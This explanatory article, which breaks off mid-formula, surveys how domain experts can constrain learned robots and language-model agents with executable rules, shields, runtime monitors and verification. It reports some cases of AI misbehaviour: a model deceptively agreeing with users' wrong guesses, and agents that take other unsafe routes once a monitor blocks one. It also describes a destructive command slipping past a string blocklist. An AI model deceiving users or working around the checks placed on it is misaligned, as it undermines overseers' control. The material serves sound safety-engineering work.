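# Letting domain experts forbid behaviours of learned agents with executable rules

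## Who writes the rules and how a rule can bind a learned agent

A learned agent is a system that learns from training how to choose its actions, instead of following steps written by a programmer. Some learned agents are robots, in which a trained function called the controller picks each movement. Others are language models that write tool calls, which are requests to run an operation outside the model, such as cancelling a booking or deleting a file. Both kinds work in fields that already had rules. The people who know those rules best, such as nurses, lawyers, airline staff and safety officers, are domain experts, meaning that they know the field but have no training in machine learning. One way for them to forbid a behaviour is with an executable rule, a statement that a machine can apply to the agent's behaviour without a person interpreting it each time.

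### Why nobody can just delete the behaviour

A programmer can stop an ordinary program from doing something by finding and removing the line of code responsible. A trained network has no such line, because its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers that training has adjusted together, and no single number stands for an action such as "open the valve".

*Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) illustrates the difficulty. One model answered correctly when asked a neutral question about where Concorde was assembled, but when instructed to keep the user happy, it agreed with the user's wrong guess. Removing this behaviour meant removing a link between a kind of situation and a kind of answer, since there was no false belief to correct and no string of text that training could simply make less likely.

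Tang and Khanna largely removed the deception by retraining the model. The obvious method was to train it to answer under pressure exactly as it does without pressure. This worked on the deception, but the model also began to ignore its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and to reveal secrets the prompt had asked it to keep. Tang and Khanna's own method avoided this damage and cut deception on unseen questions from over 50% to under 3%. Retraining takes specialists, though, and ten further training steps on deceptive examples could still bring most of the deception back.

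Training a model to forget something can also affect what it says about unrelated subjects. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) tests a model that researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The model became slightly vaguer and slightly more often wrong about unrelated people and things. Experts also cannot rely on inspecting the network to find unwanted behaviour before it happens. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a survey of learned robot controllers, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) list poor interpretability among the controllers' well-known weaknesses.

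Only people with access to the model and the skill to retrain it can do any of this work. A ward nurse has neither, and the engineers who have both may never have worked on a ward. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) write in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* that people without technical training ask for things nobody can build, and that engineers miss the finer points of what those people meant.

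A language model can translate a plain-language rule into an executable one, but someone who knows what the rule should mean still has to check the result. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of machine translations from plain language into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

### Events, traces and two sorts of requirement

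An event is a named occurrence that a rule can refer to, such as "door opens" on a washing machine. A trace is the recorded sequence of events and states in one run, such as a single wash: door closes, water flows in, drum turns, water drains, door opens. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, for instance that the door never opens while there is water in the drum. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for instance that every wash that starts also ends.

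Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states σ (a run that stops repeats its last state forever) and a property P as the set of runs that it permits. P is a safety property if every forbidden run goes wrong at some definite point, after which nothing can repair it:

$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\; \forall \beta:\; \sigma_i\beta \notin P$$

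Here σᵢ is the first i states of the run and β is any continuation. Once the water is on the kitchen floor, no later good conduct takes it back. P is a liveness property if every finite beginning α still has some continuation that satisfies it:

$$\forall \alpha\; \exists \beta:\; \alpha\beta \in P$$

No finite trace can prove a violation of a liveness property such as "the wash eventually ends", because a wash that has run for nine hours may still end. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

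Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. "Every wash ends within three hours" is a safety property because the machine breaks it at a definite moment, when a wash runs past three hours. Software that watches a trace can detect that violation, but it can never detect a violation of "every wash eventually ends", because an unfinished wash could still end later.

Most of what domain experts want to forbid takes the form of a safety property. The newsletter Computer Things says that a system that does nothing satisfies all safety properties, which is true of pure prohibitions but not of deadlines. A figure for how rarely an agent breaks its rules therefore means little without a figure for how much work it finishes.

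### Four points at which a rule can act

A rule can bind an agent during training, as a penalty. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and training strengthens those that earn reward. Designers can add a cost for each breach of a rule and train the agent to maximise expected reward while keeping expected cost at or below a limit d. Corsi, Yerushalmi and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Robotics via Scenario-Based Programming*, trained a small floor robot this way. The agent learns to do its job within the rule and needs no extra machinery afterwards, but the limit applies only to the average cost across runs. If each breach costs 1 and d = 1, a controller that breaks the rule ten times in one run out of ten, and never in the other nine, meets the limit. For this reason, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based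 Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, consider such methods unsuitable for highly safety-critical work.

A rule can be checked as a property of the finished agent. An engineer gives a verification program the trained network, a condition on its inputs and a description of the forbidden output, and the program searches for an input that meets the condition and produces that output. Corsi and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that should output less than 40 for all non-negative inputs. The inputs 2 and 3 produce 48, so the property fails, and the engineer has a concrete case to study. If the search proves that no such input exists, the property holds for every input that meets the condition, including untested ones, which no other point of enforcement can guarantee.

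However, the guarantee covers only the condition that was checked and the model used to check it, and checking an agent does not repair it. Manganaris and colleagues distinguish this kind of proof from falsification, which searches for violations and guarantees nothing if it finds none. *AutoSpec* (2026) calls verification before deployment intractable for language-model agents, which take free text as input and work in open-ended environments.

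A rule can bind a learned agent at the moment of action, through a monitor that checks each proposed action and blocks or replaces forbidden ones. Robotics researchers call this monitor a shield. Goodall and Belardinelli's shield lets the learned controller act as long as a simple backup controller could still return the system to safety, and otherwise hands control to the backup. They prove that, under their assumptions, the system stays within its safe states for the whole run with probability at least 1 − ε, where the designer picks ε. The proof concerns the backup and the predictions of how the system moves, so the learned controller can be any network.

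Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, compared shields with penalties in a simulated city, where an agent had to reach a goal without driving into pedestrians. On a map where the agent sometimes slid on in its previous direction, a shield that had learned beforehand which manoeuvres were safe cut violations during training by 99% compared with two penalty-based methods. A shield that learned this during training cut them by 79% and 80%. The comparison somewhat favours shields, because the experiment assumed correct rules and noise-free sensors, and because an agent can learn from a penalty only after doing something wrong. Blocking individual steps also has a limit, since a step can be harmless in itself but leave no room to brake. The prepared shield, which judged whole manoeuvres, had 98% fewer violations than one that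 judged single steps.

A common problem with language-model agents is that when a rule blocks one unsafe action, they find another. Dantas and colleagues describe an experiment in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they took other unsafe routes. This is a single study, and the reviewers ask for a replication.

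Blocking actions is also a poor way to correct omissions. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) divides the failures of customer-service agents into forbidden actions and skipped steps, such as failing to identify the customer. A monitor can withhold a refund until the agent has checked the customer's identity, but it cannot make the agent carry out the check.

The operator can write the rule as text in the agent's system prompt and rely on the model to follow it. Text can state any requirement that a manual can, including ones that depend on tone or good sense, and anyone can change it in a minute, but it does not guarantee that the model will comply. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) gave an airline's policy to three language models, all of which now have newer successors, and then added a second agent to check whether they followed it. The share of tasks that succeeded in all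 four attempts rose by 6 to 12 percentage points, so the text alone had left failures that a checker could prevent.

Where a rule acts is a separate choice from the language it is written in. Calinescu and colleagues propose using one set of rules to label training data, to block actions at runtime, and as the properties that engineers verify before release.

### Four languages for writing the rule

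Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about order and time. Amir Pnueli brought it to the study of programs in 1977. It adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic, so that the washing-machine rule becomes "always: if the door is open, there is no water in the drum". It is widely used in research on language-model agents, and 13 of the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed are based on some version of it.

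Scenario-based programs developed from the live sequence charts that Werner Damm and David Harel published in 2001. Engineers already drew charts of the messages that parts of a system might exchange, and Damm and Harel added a way to mark what must happen. Each scenario in a scenario-based program is itself a small program that covers one aspect of behaviour. It runs alongside the other scenarios and can request, wait for or block events.

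Alan Turing described assertions in 1949, when he suggested that programmers write down definite claims about a routine that another person could check one at a time. A runtime assertion is code that checks a proposed action just before the agent carries it out. It relies on predicates, which are yes-or-no tests such as "is this command destructive?", and much of its quality depends on how well they are written.

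Written policies are rules for an agent in ordinary language. Companies have long given their staff such rules, for example in manuals on who can get a refund and when. An operator can now paste the same manual into a language model's system prompt, and the model will more or less follow it.

### Four tests for comparing them

A language's expressiveness is the range of requirements it can express. It can express a requirement if some rule in it permits exactly the traces that the requirement permits. For example, a language that cannot represent the order of events cannot express "check identity before refunding", however skilled the writer is.

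Checkability by experts is the rate at which domain experts correctly judge which behaviour a rule allows after reading it. It measures only reading, so an expert may score well without being able to write a rule. It matters a great deal when engineers or language models write the rules, because the expert's reading is then the only safeguard against a rule that is precise but wrong.

A loophole is behaviour that satisfies the rule as written but defeats what its author meant. *AutoSpec* mentions a common rule for coding agents that blocks any command containing `rm -rf /`, an instruction to delete everything on the machine. The same instruction with its options typed separately, `rm -r -f /`, gets through because it does not contain that exact text. The opposite fault, which Calinescu and colleagues call over-restrictiveness, occurs when the rules forbid something the system exists to do.

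A conflict occurs when no available behaviour satisfies all the rules that apply. For example, if the washing machine had a second rule that the door must open at once when the smoke alarm sounds, it could not obey both rules if the alarm sounded while the drum was full. For each language here, it is useful to know whether anyone can find conflicts before the agent encounters them, and what the agent does when it encounters one that nobody found.

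### Who actually wrote the rules

Researchers in this field often say that domain experts can use their rule languages, but they seldom test this. Corsi and colleagues write that scenarios let experts express their requirements directly, but the researchers wrote all three of the robot's scenarios themselves, after watching it misbehave. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), developers specify the rules, and the paper claims that practitioners can benefit because language models can generate formal rules from a plain-language policy. *Soteria* (2026) also starts from a language model's draft of an airline's rules, followed by a validation step. Calinescu and colleagues have better grounds than most for saying that experts can use their rule language, because people with and without technical training helped define it.

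*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) collected 25 papers that described temporal-logic rules as interpretable by humans, and found that none had tested this on anyone other than its own authors. A rule that a researcher wrote for a demonstration can show that the enforcement works, but it is very weak evidence that a nurse could have written the rule or would notice a mistake in it. What a study shows therefore depends partly on who wrote its rules.

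## A floor robot trained under scenarios that block actions

In 2022 Corsi and colleagues trained a small floor robot under three rules written as scenarios. To their knowledge, they were the first to combine scenario-based programming with constrained reinforcement learning. The study started this line of work but does not represent its current state, since the robot's network is tiny and much of the later research concerns agents built on language models. However, the study is small enough that a reader can follow a rule from its text to the trained robot's behaviour. The researchers also printed their rules in full, so anyone can check them for conflicts and loopholes.

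### Requesting, waiting and blocking

A scenario-based program runs in rounds. At the start of each round, every scenario declares which events it requests, which it waits for without requesting them, and which it blocks. The program then selects one event that at least one scenario requests and no scenario blocks. If scenario i requests the events in the set Rᵢ and blocks those in Bᵢ, the selected event comes from

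$$\bigcup_i R_i \;\setminus\; \bigcup_i B_i$$

An event cannot be selected if any scenario blocks it, no matter how many others request it. Once an event is selected, every scenario that requested or waited for it moves on to its next step. The others stay where they are, and a new round begins.

Corsi and colleagues illustrate this with a water tank. One scenario waits for the event "water low" and then requests "add hot" three times. Another does the same with "add cold". The six additions can happen in any of 20 orders, including some with three hot additions in a row. An engineer who wants a steadier temperature can add a third scenario, which blocks "add cold" until some hot water has gone in, then blocks "add hot" until some cold has, and so on. The only order left is hot, cold, hot, cold, hot, cold.

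The engineer gets this result without editing the two original scenarios, which is the method's main attraction for someone who wants to forbid behaviours. A new prohibition is a new scenario, and its author needs to know the names of the events but not the code that requests them.

A trained network can replace the scenarios that make requests. Corsi and colleagues matched each of the robot's possible actions to an event and treated the network's choice as a request from outside the program. Their own scenarios only wait for the robot's next action and block certain actions, without requesting any.

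### Three rules for a robot without a map

The robot, a Turtlebot 3, had to reach a target without a map and without hitting anything. Its network received nine numbers: seven distance readings from a laser scanner, plus the distance and direction of the target. The robot could move forward, turn left by 30° or turn right by 30°, but it could not choose to stand still. Training rewarded progress towards the target, with a bonus of 1 for arriving and a penalty of 1 for a collision.

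Robots trained on this reward usually reached the target, but they wasted time and energy on the way. Some turned back and forth on the spot, some made many turns in one direction when a few in the other would have been enough, and some turned away from a target that was straight ahead with nothing in between. The researchers wrote one scenario against each behaviour.

The appendix to *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2022) contains all three scripts in Python. In outline, the one against back-and-forth turning works like this:

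```
blocked = empty list
repeat forever:
    wait for the robot's next action, while blocking every event in the list
    if it was FORWARD:  empty the list
    if it was LEFT:     add RIGHT to the list
    if it was RIGHT:    add LEFT to the list
```

Once the robot has turned left, it may keep turning left, but it may not turn right until it has moved forward.

The rule against long turns counts consecutive turns in one direction and blocks that direction when the count reaches a limit. The rule against turning when the path is clear uses the sensor readings included in each event. It blocks turns in both directions if the front reading and its two neighbours show enough free space and the target is almost straight ahead.

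The two rules about sequences of turns need memory, because a condition on the current sensor readings alone cannot express "no right turn after a left turn". A scenario has this memory because it keeps its place between events. The network lacks it, since none of its nine inputs records its last action. Reinforcement learning normally assumes that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, and a cost that depends on earlier turns can break that assumption. Corsi, Yerushalmi and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this difficulty in *Enforcing Specific Behaviours via Constrained DRL and Scenario-Based Programming*, a revised version of the study, and leave it to future work.

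### How a blocked action becomes a cost

During training, the scenarios do not physically stop the robot. If the network picks a blocked action, the robot carries it out and the training program records a cost. For rule k, the cost of a step is

$$c_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if rule } k \text{ blocks the chosen action} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Adding up these costs over an episode (one attempt to reach the target) gives the number of times that the robot broke rule k. Let J_R(π) be the expected reward of a controller π, J_k(π) its expected number of breaches of rule k, and d_k the number that the designer is willing to tolerate. Training looks for the controller that solves

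$$\max_\pi \; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_k(\pi) \le d_k \text{ for every } k$$

Learning algorithms handle a single quantity more easily than a quantity with side conditions. The standard remedy is to give each rule a price λ_k, called a Lagrange multiplier, and to solve

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J_R(\pi) - \sum_k \lambda_k \,\bigl(J_k(\pi) - d_k\bigr)$$

(The paper swaps "max" and "min", which must be a slip, because the robot would then minimise its reward.) Training adjusts the network to raise this expression and the penalty weights λ_k to lower it. While the robot breaks rule k more often than d_k allows, lowering the expression means raising λ_k, so breaches are penalised more heavily. Once the robot is under the limit, λ_k falls again. Because training adjusts the weights, nobody has to guess the right values in advance.

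The plain version of this method was unstable. Prices could climb quickly in the first stages of training, and the robots then learned to avoid breaches without learning to reach the target. Corsi and colleagues made several changes:

- They multiplied the reward by a weight α at least as large as all the prices together. They then rescaled everything so that α and the prices add up to 1 and the prices never make up more than half. Raw prices of 3, 2 and 1, for example, become 0.25, 0.17 and 0.08, which leaves 0.5 for the reward.
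- They started all prices at zero and adjusted them at a tenth of the speed at which they adjusted the network.
- They did not let the prices move at all until the robot had reached its target in more than 60% of the last 100 episodes.

The robot therefore learned its task first and the rules afterwards. But the cap on penalty weights weakens the rules. In the textbook method, the weight on a persistently broken rule can rise until breaking it is never worthwhile. Under the cap, a forbidden action never counts for more than one unit of reward, the same as a collision, so a controller that gains enough by breaking a rule can keep breaking it. The revised version explicitly treats each limit as a budget for breaches, and its authors believe that a controller with no breaches is almost impossible to train.

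### The earlier attempt with fixed penalties

The self-adjusting penalty grew out of an earlier study that used a fixed one. In *Scenario-Assisted Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yerushalmi, Amir and colleagues (2022) worked with Aurora, a learned agent that decides how fast a computer sends data over the internet. Aurora could take more than its share of a connection by repeatedly raising its sending rate. The researchers wrote one scenario that blocked further increases after several in a row. Whenever Aurora chose a blocked increase during training, they replaced its reward for that step with a penalty of 4.5.

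This cut the share of steps that broke the rule from 9–11% to about 0.34%, and Aurora ended up with a similar overall reward. But training took about 40,000 epochs (rounds of training), compared with about 3,000 without the rule. The researchers also had to find the penalty of 4.5 by trial and error. Penalties below 2 had too little effect, and penalties of 10 or more stopped Aurora from learning its main job.

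Three rules might need three such figures, and each new rule could mean changing the figures already chosen. Corsi and colleagues tested this approach on the robot for the revised version of their study, with penalties of 0.1, 1.0 and 1.5. Robots trained with the lowest penalty reached their targets but kept breaking the rules, while those trained with the higher ones mostly kept the rules but did the job badly. With adjustable penalties, the robots reached their targets about as well as with the lowest fixed penalty and kept the rules about as well as with the higher ones.

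Another reason to prefer limits is that a safety officer can sensibly say how many breaches per run are tolerable, whereas hardly anyone outside machine learning could say how many units of reward to subtract for each one.

### What changed in the robot's behaviour

Corsi and colleagues trained each kind of controller more than 100 times from different random starting points. Robots trained on the reward alone reached the target in about 87% of episodes, compared with about 95% for robots trained with all three rules. Without the rules, a robot turned back and forth about 13 times per episode, made about 3 overlong turns, and turned away from a clear path about 17 times. Training with the rules almost eliminated all three habits. These figures come from a simulator, and the researchers report that the physical robot behaved similarly.

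The improvement in success is surprising, because a robot with more restrictions has fewer ways to reach its target. Corsi and colleagues credit the expert knowledge in the rules. That is plausible, since a robot that dithers wastes moves, but the comparison does not establish it, because the rule-trained robots also had a modified training method. The paper also mentions agents trained on the reward alone that succeeded about 95% of the time. The results are good evidence that the rules did not harm performance, but weaker evidence that they improved it.

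A standard version of the Lagrange method also reduced breaches but did not reach a high success rate. So a rule-writer would have needed the researchers' changes to the training method, as well as the scenarios, to get these results.

### What verification found in 120 networks

To check the networks beyond the simulator, the researchers took 60 networks trained on the reward alone and 60 trained with all three rules, each with a success rate of at least 85%. They used Marabou, a verification program for neural networks, to search each one for an input that would make it break a rule. Each search could take up to 36 hours and 6 GB of memory.

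| Rule | Training | Breach found | Obedience proved | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No back-and-forth turning | Reward only | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| No back-and-forth turning | With rules | 22 | 38 | 0 |
| No overlong turns | Reward only | 51 | 0 | 9 |
| No overlong turns | With rules | 0 | 41 | 19 |
| No turning when clear | Reward only | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| No turning when clear | With rules | 9 | 34 | 17 |

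Marabou did not prove that any of the reward-only networks obeyed any rule. The rule-trained networks did far better, but 22 of the 60 would still turn back and forth on some input, even though this behaviour had almost vanished from the simulated runs. The results can differ because a simulator samples the situations that a robot usually meets, while Marabou searches every combination of sensor readings, including some that may never occur in a real room. The simulated average is probably the figure that matters for a habit that wastes a little battery, but 22 out of 60 would be a very bad result for a rule whose breach could kill someone.

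Only 34 of the 60 rule-trained networks had a proof for the clear-path rule, so at most 34 had proofs for all three rules. The method also seems far from handling anything as large as a language model. A fifth of the searches on the rule-trained networks ended without an answer, even though each network has, by the paper's description, fewer than 1,500 adjustable numbers.

The proofs concern wasteful turning. None of the three rules is about collisions, so a robot proven to follow all three could still drive into a wall. The researchers therefore claim too much when they write, in the introduction to the 2022 paper, that verification proved their method produces agents that are safe to deploy in any environment.

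### Eight left turns and a wall

In the 2022 paper, Corsi and colleagues do not examine whether their rules can conflict, but stepping through the printed scripts by hand shows that the rules can.

Suppose the robot keeps turning left. After the first turn, the back-and-forth rule blocks right turns. Under the rule against long turns, the first turn sets the direction and leaves the count at zero, the next six raise it to six, and the eighth triggers a block on left turns. With both turns blocked, the robot can only move forward. There may be a wall in front, since neither script accounts for obstacles, and the robot cannot stand still.

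No scenario blocks the forward event, so the program always has a permitted event, and software that searched for a state with every event blocked would find nothing wrong. The two turning rules conflict with the requirement to avoid collisions, which the researchers had put into the reward rather than a rule. The automatic conflict detection that researchers have developed for care robots' rules would miss this conflict unless somebody first wrote the ban on collisions as a rule too.

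A robot that chooses well will never end up in this position, because it can reach any of the 12 possible headings in at most six turns in one direction or the other. But the researchers wrote the rule against long turns because some robots did not choose well.

A monitor that enforced these scenarios at the moment of action would send the robot into the wall. A robot trained with penalties can break a rule instead. Because the penalties are capped, one forbidden turn is penalised no more than a collision, and a collision also ends the run, so turning is usually the better choice. If the robot needed several forbidden turns to get clear, however, their total penalty could exceed that of the crash. No expert chose this balance, which follows from a cap that the researchers introduced to keep training stable.

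The revised version does list conflicting constraints as a limitation, because they may make training harder and produce over-cautious robots, but it does not mention this case.

The same exercise reveals a mistake in the limit. The rule is named for preventing turns larger than 180° (six turns), the caption under the script describes a limit of seven consecutive turns (210°), and the script allows eight (240°). Eight left turns leave the robot facing the same way as four right turns, so the rule permits the kind of waste it was meant to prevent. The script for Aurora has a similar error. Yerushalmi and colleagues say it blocks the third increase in a row, but the printed code blocks the fourth.

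The code that the researchers ran may have been different. Still, the errors were published even though David Harel, who helped invent scenarios, is an author of both papers. A domain expert who approved the overlong-turn rule because of its name would have approved a rule that does something other than what the name describes.

### A loophole one step long

A single forward step resets both turning rules. A robot can therefore turn left, step forward, turn right, step forward and turn left again without breaking either rule. It can also make eight left turns, step forward once and make eight more. The clear-path rule prevents such behaviour only when the target is straight ahead and the way is open. The reward discourages it a little, because each step is penalised by 0.001 and a robot that keeps turning makes slower progress.

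Nobody knows whether the trained robots did this, because the study counted only breaches of the rules as the scripts define them, and wobbling does not count as one. The reported near-disappearance of unwanted behaviour therefore covers only behaviour that the scripts can detect.

Requiring several forward steps before the block on the opposite turn lifts would prevent more wobbling, but it would also block some sensible driving. A robot steering around a table leg, for example, may have good reason to turn left, move forward once and turn right. Someone who has watched the robot at work is best placed to decide whether to make the rule stricter.

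### Who can write and read a scenario

The researchers who had watched the robot wrote the rules themselves, and their 2022 paper lists as a limitation that users must already know scenario-based programming. They tested at most three rules at once.

*Teaching Scenario-Based Programming* (Alexandron, Armoni and colleagues, 2017) gives some evidence on how hard that knowledge is to acquire. It describes a 45-hour course that taught live sequence charts, the visual form of scenarios, to a class of 19 students in their last year of high school. Average marks on three exams after the course were between 89% and 92%. One group modelled an elevator and used forbidden scenarios to represent its safety requirements. This was the students' own idea, and the teacher had mentioned forbidden scenarios only very briefly.

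That is an encouraging sign that blocking comes naturally to people who think about safety. But these students were specialising in computer science and had already studied it for at least 180 hours, mainly programming. The team that designed the course also marked the exams. Forty-five hours is also a lot to ask of a ward nurse.

People with no programming background, such as nurses, might even have an advantage, because they have no programming habits to unlearn. Alexandron, Armoni and colleagues found in *The Effect of Previous Programming Experience on the Learning of Scenario-Based Programming* that experienced programmers misunderstood the new concepts and sometimes distorted them so that they could keep using familiar patterns. However, Ashrov, Gordon and colleagues report in *Structured behavioral programming idioms* that the constructs are verbose and complex, and that even developers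 who use them regularly rely on particular patterns to manage them.

In *A Study on the Comprehensibility of Behavioral Programming Variants*, Ashrov, Sturm and colleagues (2025) tested how well 109 engineering students could read scenarios for a simulated taxi. The scenarios included a rule against circling on the spot, which the researchers adapted from the Turtlebot work. The students had to work out what a set of scenarios would do, judge whether it matched a stated requirement, and identify the requirement behind a piece of code. The students had already had a lecture, an online course and a homework assignment on the method.

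Third-year information systems students who read ordinary scenarios answered 75% of the questions correctly, and fourth-year software engineering students answered 83% correctly. Other students from these two groups read a variant that separates the conditions under which a rule applies from what the rule does. They scored 61% and 74%, although they seemed to do slightly better on the most complicated override rules. The students chose their own sessions, so other differences between them may have affected this comparison. The absolute scores matter more here. Even with ordinary scenarios, future engineers with recent training got between a sixth and a quarter of the questions wrong, and people with no training in software would probably not do better. None of these studies tested nurses, lawyers or anyone outside computing and engineering.

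### Scenarios drafted by a language model

If experts cannot write scenarios, a language model might write them from a description. Berzack and Katz (2025), in *On Integrating Large Language Models and Scenario-Based Programming for Improving Software Reliability*, tried this with Connect4, a board game where two players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four. They described one behaviour at a time, had the model draft a scenario for it, and read the draft before adding it to the program. They used GPT-4 and later a Claude model, both since superseded.

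At first the model used functions that did not exist. It also misunderstood what single scenarios were for. When asked for one that would only request the opponent's moves in a chosen column, it tried to work out where the disc would land, which was another scenario's job. Its answers improved with explanations and examples. To find further mistakes, the researchers ran a verification program that searched for games the agent would lose, and gave those games to the model. In one of them the opponent had three discs on a diagonal with both ends open. The model could not identify the problem, but it wrote a scenario to prevent it after the researchers explained it.

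The finished program won every game against three other Connect4 programs. The whole game was too large to verify, but the researchers proved that their agent would win from six fixed openings, whatever the opponent did. Counterexamples of this sort might suit domain experts, because judging a losing game takes knowledge of the game rather than the code. But Berzack and Katz did the describing, reading and correcting themselves, so the study does not show that anyone else could.

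A conflict much like the robot's also arose in a game, where some scenarios blocked moves that could give the opponent an opening later. Sometimes one of those moves would have won the game immediately, but the agent had to pass it up because a block always takes precedence under the ordinary rules of scenario-based programming.

They adopted the language model's suggestion to attach a priority to each request and each block. A request can now override a block of lower priority, but no request can override a block of infinite priority. The Turtlebot's designers could use priorities to make the ban on driving into walls absolute while letting an urgent turn override the two turning rules. But priorities take away part of the appeal of scenarios. In the Connect4 program, winning has a priority of 20,000 and blocking a threat 19,900. Someone who reads a single scenario can see what it blocks,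 but has to compare its priority with those in all the others to find out whether the block will hold.

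## Ordering rules in temporal logic for an agent that calls tools

A scenario is a small program that enforces an order of events by tracking which step it has reached. Temporal logic expresses the same requirement as a single formula, which is either true or false of a given trace. For example, many call centres have a rule to identify the customer before opening the account. Suppose a language-model agent does this work with three tool calls: *identify*, *open* (which opens the account) and *hours* (which looks up the shop's opening times).

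### Building the formula

The agent's trace is a finite list of tool calls at positions 0, 1, 2 and so on. Temporal operators relate what is true at one position to what is true at later ones. These definitions follow *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that steers language-model agents through company manuals.

| Operator | Symbol | True at position i if |
|---|---|---|
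| next | X p | position i + 1 exists and p is true there |
| eventually | F p | p is true at i or at some later position |
| always | G p | p is true at i and at every later position |
| until | p U q | q is true at some position j, no earlier than i, and p is true at every position from i up to but not including j |

A formula is true of a whole trace if it is true at position 0. "Next" is always false at the last position because nothing follows.

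An obvious first attempt at the rule is "not open, until identify". This turns out to be too strict. "Until" requires the identification to happen at some point, so a customer who only asks about opening hours and hangs up would make the agent break the rule. The remedy is to add the case in which the agent never opens the account at all:

$$(\neg \textit{open} \;\, U \;\, \textit{identify}) \;\lor\; G\, \neg \textit{open}$$

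Logicians call this combination "weak until". *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses the same form for a rule that an agent may issue a refund only after checking the refund policy.

In the good trace *hours*, *identify*, *open*, the identification is at position 1, so "not open" has to hold only at position 0. It does, because the agent was looking up the opening hours there. The left half of the formula is therefore true, which is enough to make the whole formula true.

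In the bad trace the order is *hours*, *open*, *identify*. The identification is at position 2, so "not open" would have to hold at positions 0 and 1, but it fails at 1. The right half also fails at position 1, so the whole formula is false. Because the rule is a safety property, software watching the run could have detected the breach at position 1.

A duty, such as "always, if the agent opens an account, it eventually closes it", is a liveness property. The trace *identify*, *open* makes it false only for now. Xiao and colleagues therefore give an unfinished run one of four verdicts: true whatever follows, false whatever follows, true so far, or false so far. A monitor should block a call only when the verdict is "false whatever follows". When a finite trace ends, the provisional verdicts become final, so a duty can fail at a definite moment, but the monitor then has no calls left to block.

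The account formula also has two loopholes. It is true if the agent tries to identify the customer and the tool returns "not found", or if the agent identifies Ann and opens Bob's account.

### From a formula to a shield

Software can turn any such formula into an automaton, a small machine that reads a trace one event at a time and stores only the information needed to check the rule. The automaton for the account rule has three states: *unidentified*, *identified* and *broken*. A successful identification moves it from *unidentified* to *identified*. Opening an account while it is still *unidentified* moves it to *broken*, which it can never leave.

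In 2018 Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues used automata of this kind to shield reinforcement learning agents. Their method also handles actions that break no rule themselves but make a later breach unavoidable. Suppose the company adds a second rule that after logging a stolen card, the agent must open the account within the next two calls so that it can freeze the card.

$$G\,\bigl(\textit{log} \rightarrow (X\, \textit{open} \,\lor\, X X\, \textit{open})\bigr)$$

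An agent that logs the report before identifying the caller has broken neither rule. It can use its next tool call to identify the caller, and if that works, it can open the account in time. But if the tool returns "not found", opening the account breaks one rule and leaving it closed breaks the other.

To rule this out in advance, the designer combines the automaton with a model of the surroundings, which lists the possible results of every action. Each combined state records both what the rules need to remember and what situation the agent is in. The computation then works backwards from failure. Let L₀ be the states in which the agent has already broken a rule, and let

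$$L_{k+1} = L_k \cup \{\, s : \text{every action in } s \text{ has a possible result in } L_k \,\}$$

The set grows until a round adds nothing. It then contains every state in which the agent can no longer guarantee avoiding a breach, and the shield removes any action that could lead to one of these states. In the example, "card logged, caller unidentified, one call left" joins the set in the first round, and "card logged, caller unidentified, two calls left" joins it in the second. The shield therefore removes *log* until the agent has identified the caller, and leaves all other choices to the agent.

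A bank may not want that result, since a caller who cannot prove their identity may still have had a card stolen. The method also requires a complete and finite model of what can happen, which is realistic for a robot on a grid but much less so for an agent whose customers can type anything.

### The rule language of Agent-C

*Agent-C*, the system that *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* presented in December 2025, does without a model of the surroundings and compares each proposed tool call with the trace so far. Its rules use five forms, which developers can combine with "and", "or" and "not":

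- Forall: every call to a tool meets a condition, for example that a delete command never targets a certain folder.
- Exists: at least one call to a tool meets a condition.
- Before: whenever the agent calls tool A, it has already called tool B.
- After: whenever the agent calls tool A, it calls tool B later.
- Seq: the agent calls A and later B at some point in the run.

Before is the form that matters for the account rule. With conditions φ₁ and φ₂ on the two calls, it means:

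$$\forall t:\; (\text{call}_t = A \,\land\, \varphi_1) \;\Rightarrow\; \exists t' < t:\; (\text{call}_{t'} = B \,\land\, \varphi_2)$$

In a slightly simplified notation, the account rule becomes:

```
before(
    open(customer = c),  True,
    f: identify(email = anything),
    output(f) != "not found"  and  output(f) == c
)
```

The last line closes both loopholes by requiring that the identification succeeded and returned the customer whose account the agent now wants to open. Rules can also use facts that never appear in the trace, such as which customer an order belongs to. The tool developers supply small read-only functions that look up these facts in the company's database.

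The language has no "next" operator, so it cannot express "within two calls". Its argument order is also easy to confuse. The researchers' example of combining rules is meant to require tool P₀, then P₁, before P₂, but under their definition the printed formula requires P₂ first, then P₁, then P₀.

### How a solver checks a proposed call

When the model proposes a tool call, Agent-C provisionally adds it to the trace τ. It then translates the trace and the rules Ψ into first-order logic and passes both to Z3, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. Agent-C allows the call only if Z3 finds that

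$$[\![\tau]\!] \land [\![\Psi]\!]$$

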